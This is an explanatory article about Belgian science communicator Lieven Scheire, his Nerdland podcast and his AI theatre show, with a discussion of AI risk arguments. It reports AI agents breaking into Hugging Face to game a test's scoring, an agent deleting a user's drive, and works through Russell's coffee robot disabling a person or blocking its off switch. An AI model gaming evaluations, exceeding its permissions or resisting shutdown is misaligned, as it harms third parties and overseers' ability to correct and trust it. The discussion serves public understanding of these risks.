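# Lieven Scheire on artificial intelligence: progress, work and risk

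## From sketch comedy to the Nerdland podcast

Lieven Scheire (born 1981) is a Belgian comedian, television presenter and science communicator from Wachtebeke in East Flanders. He hosts Nerdland, a Dutch-language podcast about science and technology news, and helps run a yearly festival of the same name. Since the early 2020s he has toured with a theatre show that explains artificial intelligence (AI) to people without a technical background, first in Belgium and the Netherlands and in 2026 in the United Kingdom. He does no AI research himself. In *Hetty Helsmoortel and Lieven Scheire*, Hilte (2025) calls him and his Nerdland colleague Helsmoortel "science watchers", people who follow science news closely and explain it to the public in plain language.

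### Physics, pubs and Neveneffecten

As a teenager, Scheire wavered between film school and physics. He chose physics after a conversation with a Belgian film director, he told Narkunaite (2026) in *An Interview with Lieven Scheire*, because a physicist could still become a director later, but someone who began in film could not easily switch to physics. He enrolled at Ghent University, started doing stand-up in pubs as a student and won the Lunatic Stand-up Comedy Award in 2002. He told Hilte that he decided to wait and see whether physics or comedy would offer him something first. Comedy did so in the last year of his master's, when the production company Woestijnvis gave his comedy group a trial contract, and he put his studies on hold for television.

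He did not finish the degree, but publicity for his shows, including his own website, calls him a physicist, and Narkunaite writes "Dr Scheire". His doctorate is honorary. The University of Antwerp chose him and Helsmoortel for the honour in March 2025 for their work making science accessible.

Scheire founded the comedy group Neveneffecten (Dutch for "side effects") with Jonas Geirnaert. In their first television appearance the two men, dressed as giant rabbits, beat up a large teddy bear. Viewers hated it, but the fuss prompted Koen De Poorter to get in touch and join. The group won the jury prize at a student cabaret festival in Groningen in 2003, and a year later their stage technician, Jelle De Beule, became its fourth member. They toured Flanders and the Netherlands, made a sketch series for the public channel Canvas in 2005 and reached prime time in 2006 with *Willy's en Marjetten*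 on één, the main Flemish public channel.

*Basta*, in 2011, was more confrontational. For the first episode, the four spent a year fooling the Flemish press with a fake research centre called Data Driven. The second episode exposed fraud at television quiz channels, which Flemish broadcasters took off the air within a day.

### Science as a night out

Scheire's early television work did not involve science. But his colleagues at Woestijnvis knew him for emailing physics facts around the company, so when the talk show *De laatste show* started a science slot, its makers asked him to do the physics. He told Hilte he noticed that there was an audience for this and that few programmes served it.

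Scheire then had his own series, *Scheire en de schepping* ("Scheire and the creation") in 2012 and *De Schuur van Scheire* ("Scheire's barn") in 2015. The press release in British Comedy Guide's *The Wonderful World of Lieven Scheire* (2015) credits some episodes of the first series with a 50% market share but does not identify them. *Team Scheire*, which began in 2018, had inventors work on individual people's practical problems. In the first episode of its second season, the inventor Lynn Coorevits tried to make an operating theatre less stressful, according to Radio and Podcast's *13 Team Scheire Special Episode 1 Anthony & Lynn (Discord recording)* (2020). *Ons DNA* ("Our DNA") followed in 2022.

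Scheire devoted whole stage shows to single subjects, first special relativity, then human genetics and then AI. Special relativity is Einstein's account of how measurements of time and distance depend on the observer's motion. Scheire took his show about it to the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2015. Critics liked the explaining more than the jokes. In *The Wonderful World of Lieven Scheire*, Bennett (2015) described algebra on a whiteboard, including the formula for time dilation (the slowing of a fast-moving clock as measured by someone at rest), and judged the evening "a lecture more than it is a sciencey comedy show". He called Scheire a great communicator and recommended him for the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures, but complained that the audience had to take the conclusions more or less on trust, even with the maths on display.

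Ajderian (2015), in *Fringe Comedy Reviews*, gave the show three stars. She admired the "practiced ease" of the physics but felt that Scheire had wedged the humour in, like a favourite science teacher who breaks off to tell a joke he heard at the weekend. In Belgium, VRT NWS's *Lieven Scheire scores at the Edinburgh fringe* reported glowing reviews but also quoted the Scottish newspaper The Herald, which thought the routine close to "a well-above-average conference presentation". Both VRT NWS and Scheire's website say that the run sold out, but the room was small. Bennett saw him in the Wee Room and remarked that he played to a thousand people at a time in Belgium. A London run followed in May 2016, and BroadwayWorld's *THE WONDERFUL WORLD OF LIEVEN SCHEIRE, Soho Theatre, May 12 2016* (2016) found it delightful.

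During the Edinburgh run, Scheire published his own argument for this kind of show in *Revenge of the nerds* (Scheire, 2015). He recalls the nineteenth-century performers who filled fairground tents with sparks and static electricity, and asks how science lost that public. He blames the scientific method. He accepts that researchers have to be unmoved by the spectacular, because otherwise they may steer their results towards it. But he complains that the same restraint spread to the way scientists talk to the public, who got spreadsheets and graphs.

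Ten years later he had come to agree, more or less, with his reviewers' description of him. He told Hilte that humour was central when he did pure comedy, but that he now tries to say a lot of interesting things with an occasional joke in between.

### What Nerdland is

The core of Nerdland is the Maandoverzicht ("monthly overview"), an episode in which Scheire and a panel discuss the month's science and technology news. The format was in place by August 2020, when Nerdland (2020) listed eight voices: Scheire, Hetty Helsmoortel, Jeroen Baert, Els Aerts, Stephanie Dehennin, Natha Kerkhofs, Peter Berx and Marian Verhelst. The line-up varies, and special episodes include guests. In May 2021 the Irish comedian Dara Ó Briain joined Scheire and five others on Zoom to discuss topics ranging from Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull, to Elon Musk and the Starlink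 satellites. In the episode notes, Nerdland (2021) gives a timecode for each topic and asks listeners to send corrections. Helsmoortel told Hilte that academics do send them and that the makers always act on them.

Helsmoortel is Scheire's main partner in the project. She trained as a molecular biologist, took a doctorate in cancer research and combined a postdoctoral post with popular science before choosing the latter. Baert is a computer scientist and comedian with his own AI show, *Bedankt voor uw data* ("Thank you for your data"), which premieres in Mechelen on 23 October 2026. On his website, he says he is a little tired of the AI craze and promises to expose the hype. That view is Baert's own, as are the remarks he makes on the podcast with Scheire.

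Several other activities carry the Nerdland name. Scheire has a science slot on Qmusic's morning radio show every Tuesday, and the station also releases the slot as a podcast, according to Rephonic's *Nerdland Weekoverzicht*. A separate series, *Nerdland Makertalk*, is about people who build things. There are also books and an arena show of experiments for families, with dates in Antwerp on 28 and 29 December 2026, according to Zwartekat.nl's *Nerdland Voor Kleine Nerds 2026 met Lieven Scheire en Hetty Helsmoortel* (2026).

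Most claims about the size of the podcast's audience come from Scheire's side. The speaker biography in Tessl's *Lieven Scheire*, written for a software company's conference, gives more than 300,000 monthly listeners but doesn't explain how they were counted. In an interview with the British listings magazine What's On, Scheire called it Belgium's biggest science podcast. This claim has the best support, since Apple Podcasts ranked it first in the Belgian science chart in mid-2026. His website's claim that the podcast is in the Belgian top three is less well supported. Podstatus' *Apple Podcasts Charts*, a snapshot of all podcasts in Belgium on one day in 2025, ranks Nerdland 37th. A monthly programme probably climbs when an episode comes out and then falls, so one low ranking does not refute the claim, but it does suggest that third place is a peak.

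The Nerdland Festival grew out of the podcast and Sound of Science, an earlier festival of Helsmoortel's, and takes place on the Puyenbroeck estate in Wachtebeke. Belga News Agency's *First "Nerdland Festival" in Belgium expects 10,000 science enthusiasts* reported a forecast of 10,000 people for the first edition, in 2022. That edition had two hundred acts on ten stages, and experts monitored the scientific accuracy of what the performers said. VUB, a Brussels university whose researchers speak at the festival, put the 2023 attendance at 20,000 paying visitors. By the third edition, Scheire was describing it as "the festival I would have wanted to go to as a child", according to Belga's *Nerdland Festival showcases the science of gaming, music and film*.

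Scheire told What's On that the festival attracts 25,000 visitors a year. The Brussels Times' *Nerdland Festival 2025 attracts a record 25,000 visitors* (2025) cites the organiser Laurien Troch for the same number, but as a record for the 2025 edition, which she attributed partly to a fourth day added that year. The 2026 edition also ran for four days, from 22 to 25 May, according to VUB's announcement.

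### The turn to AI

Scheire told Narkunaite in early 2026 that his interest in AI began around 2021, when he saw software become good at recognising patterns and felt that this would be the "next big thing". He also expected the public to have questions and worries about it that a science communicator could address.

Scheire very probably chose AI as a subject before ChatGPT made it a common topic of conversation. He toured with his genetics show until the end of June 2022. Nieuwe Mensen Leren Kennen's *Uitverkocht Artificiele Intelligentie met Lieven Scheire* shows that by January 2023 someone in Eindhoven was already collecting money for tickets to the AI show on 11 April, because it had nearly sold out. Theatres book months ahead, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

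The Dutch-language show ended on 26 December 2024 in Antwerp's Lotto Arena, the largest venue Scheire had ever played, according to Beat Tickets' *Artificiële Intelligentie (A.I.)*. He took an English version to science and comedy festivals, and he says his AI talk once opened for Barack Obama when the former US president visited Belgium. A first British tour followed in March 2026, with stops including Worcester, Shrewsbury and Exeter. He has also written a beginner's book on AI. The show's own page, Lieven Scheire's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.)*, quotes a four-star review from the Flemish magazine Focus Knack.

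He told What's On that he revises the show as the field moves, since a new breakthrough changes the conversation every few months. His opinions change with the field too. The interview is undated, but he mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and it ran ahead of the March 2026 dates, so his comments on the state of AI reflect his judgement in those months.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is software made of layers of simple units, and it learns from examples how strongly to connect them. ChatGPT's developers train the model first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *Lieven Scheire review*, Gilroy, a student journalist who saw the British tour, compares the prediction step to the phone keyboard that suggests your next word. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions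 over many steps. For instance, an agent asked to repair a program can open the files, change the code, run it and try again if it fails.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. In What's On, Scheire described it as a system that "can do everything", which is looser because it could include physical work. He added that many researchers think AGI is getting closer, while others dismiss it as a pipe dream. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Baert's publicity, one might take over some day, but with a big "if", and "big" is in capitals.

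An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war or stock-market crash that AI helped to cause could do enormous harm without meeting this definition, as long as humanity could recover.

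## How Scheire and Nerdland explain AI to a general audience

The central claim of Scheire's AI show is that AI is a new kind of software that is very good at recognising patterns. He told What's On that AI has no real definition and that the name is mostly "clever marketing", because it makes people think of consciousness. There is some support for this in the name's history, since the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a 1955 proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop. The workshop took place in 1956, which Scheire treats as the start of the field.

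In the publicity on his own website, Lieven Scheire is less sober, introducing AI as the "new superhero of technology" and a possible future friend, butler or guardian angel. In the same text he asks whether computers can think and reason as people do, and answers "No, not yet, and maybe they never will". He uses everyday examples, writing that anyone who follows a Waze route or lets an email program filter out spam is already obeying an AI system.

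### From rules to a network

Scheire told What's On that for decades, programmers built AI from rules of the form "if this, then that". This works well when someone can state the rule, as with a spam filter that deletes every message containing a certain phrase. But nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what all pictures of cats have in common, since the cat may be black or white, near or far, or facing away.

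A neural network gets round this by learning from examples. Scheire says this approach suddenly started working remarkably well about ten years ago and let companies automate jobs such as picking fruit and recognising faces. The idea is much older. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple network, the perceptron, in 1958. Researchers later gained faster chips, far more data and better training methods. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

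On stage, Scheire uses the cat picture to explain how such a network learns, and tells anyone who finds it too nerdy that they may go into "standby mode". Gilroy retold the explanation in his review. He correctly writes that the trainers show the network many pictures labelled "cat" and many labelled "not cat", and that the network gradually picks up the difference. But he then writes that the program gives a value to each 1 and 0 in the picture file, perhaps plus 10 for a cat and minus 10 otherwise. The learned values, called weights, are actually attached to the connections between the network's units. They stay fixed once training ends, although the inputs change with every picture. The computer also normally decodes the file into brightness values for each pixel first, so the network doesn't receive the file's raw 1s and 0s.

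A three-pixel picture can show why this matters. Suppose 0 is a dark pixel, 1 is a bright one, and a "cat" is two ears with a gap between them. A white cat at night is then 1, 0, 1, and a black cat in the snow is 0, 1, 0. The other six possible pictures contain no cat.

Adding up fixed scores for the lit pixels cannot separate the two cats from the two blank pictures, one all dark and one all bright. The two cats together light up each pixel exactly once, and so do the two blanks. Both pairs therefore have the same combined total, whatever the scores are, so no cut-off can have both cats above it and both blanks below.

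A middle layer of two units solves the problem. Unit A multiplies the three pixels by the weights +1, −2 and +1 and adds up the results, so it responds to bright ears. Unit B has the weights −1, +2 and −1 and responds to dark ears. Each unit passes on its total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds the two signals, each with a weight of 1, and subtracts 1.5. If the result is above zero, the network labels the image "cat".

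| Picture | Pixels | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat at night | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | cat |
| Black cat in snow | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | cat |
| All bright | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no cat |
| All dark | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no cat |
| One bright ear | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | no cat |

The remaining three pictures also come out at −0.5, so the network gets all eight right.

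A person picked the weights in this example, but in training a computer finds them by correcting errors. Suppose the weight from unit A to the output starts at 0.5 instead of 1. The white cat then scores 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network fails to recognise it. The target score is 0.5, so the error is 1. A common rule multiplies the error by the signal on that connection and by a small step size, here 0.1, then adds the result to the weight. The weight rises by 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to 0.7, and the cat's score rises to −0.1. The next correction adds 0.12 to the weight, which brings the score to 0.14, and the network now recognises the cat. For weights further back, a method called backpropagation calculates how much each one contributed to the error. Image networks have millions of weights, but they learn in essentially this way.

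### Predicting the next word

Gilroy's favourite fact from the evening was that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini began as next-word predictors and still are. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again.

In the first stage of training, the text provides the right answers. If the next word is "mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 20%, its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. At 50%, it would be about 0.7. The computer adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. Gilroy's "all the sentences ever written on the internet" is an exaggeration, because developers filter what they collect. They also add other material, such as books.

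Software trained in this way can write fluently about things it has no information on. Concertnews' *A.I. about A.I. by Lieven Scheire* (2023) contains one positive, one mixed and one negative review of the show, all written by ChatGPT. The positive review praises "stunning multimedia presentations" and mentions robotic performers, who do not appear in any account by people who saw the show. The negative review criticises the production for making too little of its visuals, and ends with a note that it is entirely hypothetical.

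An engineers' society in Mechelen unintentionally ran a similar experiment after its members saw the show in March 2024. A person wrote one half of their report, ie-net's *Theatershow Lieven Scheire op zaterdag 2 Maart 2024 in het Theatrium Mechelen* (2024), and an AI wrote the other. The person recalled that Scheire had used images of a platypus on a horse at the Mechelen market to show how image software improves over the years, and that an AI had written a platypus's break-up letter. The AI half calls the evening unforgettable but does not mention the platypus.

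Gilroy concludes that ChatGPT "has no idea what anything it is saying means", but this does not follow from the fact that it predicts the next word. Predicting text well can require a model to keep track of what the text is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small network only to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the activity of the network's units, and when they altered that activity, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. This shows that a predictor can build an internal model of the thing described, though not that a chatbot understands language as people do.

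### What later training adds

Scheire told What's On that language models' answers "echo what the average internet user writes". That roughly describes a model after its first stage of training, although even then it can imitate a lawyer or a poet if the preceding text suggests one. ChatGPT had already received further training when it came out.

In early 2022, OpenAI described how it had hired people to write good answers and rank a language model's attempts, then adjusted the model's weights to make highly ranked answers more likely. The raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights and this extra training to those of a model with 175 billion weights that hadn't had it.

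Developers then began training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that have to pass a test. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for a model that had learned to predict text. DeepSeek rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers and gave it no human-written solutions to copy. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

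After this training the model still produces one word at a time, so Scheire's description of the mechanism remains correct. But a word can now get a high probability because it tends to lead to a correct proof or a working program, not only because a person would be likely to write it next. An audience that remembers only the comparison with a phone keyboard will underestimate what such a system can do.

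### Chess and pigeons

Two of the show's fun facts are about learning from success, which the keyboard comparison leaves out. Gilroy reports that an AI system mastered chess in less than four hours by playing against itself. The system was AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017. It started with the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program looked ahead along the promising lines. The system then used the results of the games to correct the network.

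AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, so the fact is correct in clock time. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and the full training run took nine hours and 44 million games. In the first match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that DeepMind had run Stockfish with unfavourable settings. A year later, DeepMind published a longer match under revised conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

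The other fact, that pigeons controlled the first guided missile, needs more correction, at least in Gilroy's wording. During the Second World War, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at the image of a target on a screen for grain. The pecks were meant to steer a gliding bomb. The birds did well in demonstrations, but the American authorities ended the project in 1944 and never used it in combat. German aircraft had already sunk ships in 1943 with radio-guided bombs steered by human operators. Still, Skinner's pigeons were a kind of pattern-recognition system that learned through rewards, which may be why Scheire wanted them in the show.

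### What audiences took away

Capitole Gent's *A.I.* lists eighteen performances of the show between 28 November 2023 and 21 November 2024, nine in Ghent, five at the Trixxo Theater and four in Antwerp. The list omits at least one performance, the Mechelen engineers' evening. The theatre Stadsschouwburg Antwerpen advertised AI as a "wondrous new form of software", which fairly summarises both Scheire's claim and his sales pitch. A filmed version in Dutch followed the December 2024 finale at the Lotto Arena. The film database TView dates the film to 10 January 2025. What's On announced five English dates for March 2026: Worcester on the 12th, Shrewsbury on the 14th, Stafford on the 18th, Lichfield on the 21st and Burton upon Trent on the 24th.

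Sarah Edwards, who reviewed the Worcester evening for SLAP Mag, found it "surprisingly reassuring". She left "slightly less baffled" than she had arrived and concluded that understanding is the best antidote to fears of a robot takeover. Gilroy brought a fellow editor who studies humanities and would not have chosen such a show. She too felt she understood AI far better afterwards, and she particularly liked the Brexit jokes.

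Gilroy remembered the ending differently from Edwards. He recalled that Scheire admitted he was uncertain and told the audience that they were right to be worried, but should learn about AI so that they could "worry about the right things". This is good advice, and more demanding than reassurance. Someone who has learned how a network recognises a cat may well stop imagining a mind behind the screen. But to decide which dangers deserve attention, they also need to know what companies and governments do with AI, and how AI systems behave when people give them tasks and tools.

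### AI on the podcast

The podcast can keep up with those developments month by month, which a theatre show cannot. The February 2023 Maandoverzicht came out about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Its AI block runs from 30:19 to 1:08:49, or 38 and a half minutes, and the topics make a good cross-section of that winter's news:

- Microsoft had just announced a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI.
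- The singer Nick Cave had reacted with disgust to lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style.
- Teachers and others wanted software that could detect AI-written text.
- An American company had planned to have an "AI lawyer" advise a defendant in court through an earpiece.
- Google had presented MusicLM, a system that turns a written description into music.
- The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, the law that now regulates AI there.

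The panel moved from money and art to law and regulation within one block. The topic list does not show how well they explained any of it or who took which view.

In 2023 the panel's AI topics were mostly about systems that produce text and music, but by January 2026 they had changed. Nerdland (2026) lists four AI software items in a row (1:40:01 to 1:52:08). In the first, a Google AI system wiped a user's entire hard drive and then produced a dramatic apology. Such a system is an AI agent, which can do harm by deleting files even if nobody believes what it writes. The second item is about something ChatGPT will agree to do but technically cannot. The last two are about vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in everyday language and the AI writes the code.

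The same episode spends more time on robots than on chatbots. From 1:08:26 the panel discussed robots for nearly fifteen minutes, covering a walking Olaf from Disney, Figure's humanoid robots, which had worked at BMW for eleven months, and a lawsuit over the safety of Figure's robots. The makers also gave an "eyeroll" award for the headline of the month, about a ChatGPT-controlled humanoid robot that shot at a person. Two episodes are too few to establish a trend, but Scheire's next show is also about humanoid robots and what they mean for people's lives and work. Capitole Gent's *Robots* lists three dates for it, starting on 21 January 2027.

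Jeroen Baert, who was on the January 2026 panel, also has a stage show about AI, *Bedankt voor uw data*, subtitled "about artificial (un)intelligence". According to the show's English page at VIERNULVIER, a Ghent arts centre, Baert has "a terminal allergy to buzzwords" and wants to show how wrong things can go, at great expense, with a technology that is supposed to change the world. He and Scheire both promise to explain what AI is and what it is not, but Scheire's publicity then turns to new abilities and Baert's to failures. The contrast is partly in how the shows are sold, since Scheire also thinks the term AI is marketing and both men tour with the same organiser, Captain Comedy.

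In 2024, employees at Microsoft's Belgian and Luxembourg branch, some of them long-time Nerdland listeners, built the Nerdland AI Assistant, which answers questions about past episodes in any language. According to Microsoft, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. Speech-recognition software first turns the episodes into text. When someone asks a question, a search system finds the relevant passages in the transcripts and show notes, and the language model GPT-4o writes an answer based on them.

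The assistant is useful to someone who half remembers an item about cicadas but not which episode it was in, or who can't read or speak Dutch. It also addresses the weakness seen in the invented theatre reviews, because the model works from a text about the subject. The model can still misread a passage, or the search system can supply the wrong one. Microsoft's account doesn't include a test of how often these errors happen.

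### Does it change what people know?

The reviews are evidence that some people enjoyed the show and felt they had learned from it, though people can feel better informed than they are. Gilroy, a physics student, says he learned loads, but his review puts the network's weights in the wrong place. He correctly remembered that the network learns from labelled examples and that a chatbot predicts words, and these larger points probably matter more for most people.

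Audience size does not settle the matter either. Nerdland's first place in Apple Podcasts' *Science* chart for Belgium reflects how many people follow and play it, and many of them presumably liked science already. A population survey such as the Digimeter, the research institute imec's yearly study of how people in Flanders use digital technology, can track how many use or know about AI. But it could not easily isolate Scheire's part in any rise, because he toured in the same years that ChatGPT spread through schools and offices and AI was constantly in the news.

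Researchers could easily run a fair test of the show by putting the same questions about AI to people who had just seen it and to people with tickets for a later date, who are equally interested but have not yet heard the explanation. Asking again after a few months would also show whether people still remembered how a network learns or only remembered the platypus from the show.

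## Whether AI could turn against people

Scheire thinks people worry about the wrong sort of AI disaster. He told What's On that the public is "fixated on the Terminator idea", referring to the 1984 film in which a military computer network builds a killer robot with glowing red eyes to destroy humanity. He said people feel reassured as long as they see no red eyes. Meanwhile, developers are training AI systems to play the stock market, and companies are selling military drones with facial recognition.

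Scheire argues that language models have no consciousness, so they contain no evil mastermind that could plot against people. Humans evolved the drive to dominate, and programs don't inherit it. As he put it, "Your PC is not angry when you turn it off." On this view, films about malicious machines are a poor guide to what might go wrong.

The interviewer had asked a chatbot whether people should fear AI and received a very dark answer. Scheire replied that chatbots echo the internet, which is a sound reason not to treat such an answer as evidence that AI intends harm. His claim about consciousness is less secure, because he also said that nobody knows what causes it in humans, and if so, nobody can completely rule it out in a machine. But his argument depends mostly on AI having no drive to dominate, so he could still make it with the weaker claim that there is no good evidence of consciousness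 in chatbots.

In the interview, Scheire does not discuss human extinction, the control of a superintelligence or regulation. The description of his 2024 book, *AI*, leaves open whether readers should be "fascinated, worried, or a bit of both." Someone could reject the Terminator image and still believe that AI might cause a catastrophe on that scale.

According to the interviewer, the show also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as saying that he fears human stupidity, not artificial intelligence. Scheire neither confirmed nor corrected the wording. It may paraphrase Harari's 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which argues that the problem with robots is the stupidity and cruelty of their human masters. Harari has since become much more worried about AI itself. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and his 2024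 book *Nexus* describes AI as an agent that can make its own decisions. The quote therefore fits Scheire's argument better than it fits Harari's current views.

### The trivial glitch

Scheire suspects that the real danger "lies in corners we can't see yet". He asks where the black swan is, meaning a rare event that almost nobody predicted and that has huge effects, and suggests it could be a seemingly trivial glitch.

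Automated trading had already produced a good example, without any AI. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new trading software but missed one of its eight servers. Old code on that server sent unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

A more frightening case came to light after Scheire's interview. *Fout van artificiële intelligentie leidde bijna tot militair conflict* (2026), Business AM's summary of a CNN investigation, reports that messages made up by a chatbot misled military commanders into mobilising troops against a nonexistent threat, which almost led to a clash between the United States and China. The chatbot did not have to be hostile to cause this, because the commanders believed its false messages.

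On a page of links on his website, Lieven Scheire's *AI Book*, Scheire recommends several AI tools but marks the agent OpenClaw "here be dragons" because of its security holes. Users can give OpenClaw access to their email, calendar and other software, so an attacker who gets into it may get into those too. The warning dates from the first months of 2026, when the program took that name.

The danger from drones with facial recognition is different because it comes from their owners, who can use a properly working drone to find and kill a person they select.

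These examples support Scheire's claim that AI can do great harm without wanting anything, but they do not show that software will never work against its operators. His black-swan argument counts slightly against ruling that out, because someone who expects the worst danger to be unforeseen has less reason to dismiss any particular danger.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker made an argument similar to Scheire's in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he argues that people fear a robot uprising because they confuse intelligence with a will to power.

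Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador developed the point in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence does not determine what that goal is. In animals, intelligence and the will to survive come together because natural selection favoured both. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so their designers can give them intelligence without a will to survive.

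LeCun and Zador think people miss this because they descend from primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank. If humans had evolved from elephants, they might see things differently. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants fight for dominance, but over mates, and LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

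Like Scheire, they have concerns about AI in general. They expect people to turn it into weapons, and they mention job losses, failures in life-critical systems and "unknown unknowns". But they write that even if robots fight a third world war, humans will command them.

The elephants are good evidence that a clever creature need not want to rule, but they are weaker evidence about machines. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner points out that evolution produces a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean nothing else can. The chess program AlphaZero shows how something similar might arise. It had no fear of death, but it protected its king because losing the king meant losing the game.

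### The robot that fetches coffee

Protecting the king in chess is an instrumental goal, one a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Staying switched on could be one too, since it would help with almost any task. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

LeCun shared his essay on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected to it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. He models this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework in which an agent chooses a series of actions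 to collect as much reward as it can.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it earns 0.99 points on average. If it presses the button, it earns 1 point. Pressing is therefore the best plan, however small the chance of being switched off, provided that pressing loses it no points. The robot presses the button because, as Russell had told *Vanity Fair*, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and not out of anger, instinct or a wish for power.

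LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a robot without safeguards. Russell's argument, he said, was like warning that cars without brakes will kill people. Designers could penalise harm to humans, for example. A penalty of half a point would change the robot's best plan, but a further option could change it again:

| What the robot can do | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Block the off switch | Best plan |
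|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 1 | not possible | Disable the person |
| Penalty of 0.5 for harm | 0.99 | 0.5 | not possible | Leave the person alone |
| Same penalty, and the switch is within reach | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | Block the switch |

If the designers also penalise blocking the switch, the robot behaves, but they have to think of this or notice the problem while they can still correct it. Zador himself raised the third possibility when he objected that an all-powerful robot would have endless ways to survive without killing anyone, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

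Zador's better objection was that a robot of ordinary strength takes a risk by attacking people, because they may retaliate. If pressing the button gave other people a 5% chance of stopping the robot, the robot would earn only 0.95 points on average and would do better to leave the person alone. This protection depends on people staying stronger than the machine, and those who fear superintelligence doubt that they will.

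### Brakes, police robots and Facebook

One of LeCun's other replies was that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. This doesn't apply to a task without an end. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, where it could always make more. Scheire uses stock-market AI as an example of a realistic danger, in contrast to the Terminator, but in Olds's example the same kind of system has a reason to resist its owner.

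LeCun also expected people to correct a machine's objectives as problems appeared, much as laws correct the behaviour of people and companies. He thought this would be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped using clicks and time spent in the app as its measures of success. Russell thought the same example supported his own view, because a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and changed it only after the damage appeared.

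As a last line of defence, LeCun proposed specialised machines that would neutralise any AI system that went wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to summarise the dispute. He took Russell to be worried that these machines would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives of their own. Bengio also warned that even if safe designs exist, one greedy or foolish person may release an unsafe one, a danger close to the Harari line in Scheire's show.

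In 2019 Bengio thought that concern was reasonable but that researchers would probably find solutions. Four years later he told Deckmyn (2023), in *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen*, that he had not taken the dangers seriously enough, and that AI systems might be smarter than people within ten years. He knew LeCun's arguments well and no longer found them reassuring, though his change of mind does not prove that the concern is justified.

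One of LeCun's replies is now out of date. He wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because each learned its task in advance and then carried it out without regard to any objective. He knew of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching a goal in the real world. AI agents now routinely invent such strategies when they write software.

### The Hugging Face break-in

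In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system into passing them, rather than trying to steal the answers.

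Scheire gave his interview before the British tour in March, so he could not have taken this into account. Part of his view fits it well, because METR's explanation is that the agents were trying to get a pass mark, which requires no Terminator-like hatred of people or ambition to rule them.

But the incident weakens the reassurance Scheire takes from AI's lack of motive. A PC that isn't angry will stay off when its owner turns it off. As far as anyone knows, the OpenAI agents had no anger or drive to dominate either, yet they attacked another company's systems, which their task did not call for. Scheire's description of AI as software that isn't "secretly plotting its next move" also looks too simple for agents that planned how to deceive their examiners.

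The incident supports Russell's more general point that a system can reach a harmful plan from a harmless-sounding goal. It differs from his robot example because the agents' main aim was to pass a test, not to stay switched on. LeCun could answer that OpenAI's brakes were bad and that engineers will build better ones. But he had said that only stupid or incompetent people would leave such gaps, and OpenAI is one of the most experienced AI developers in the world.

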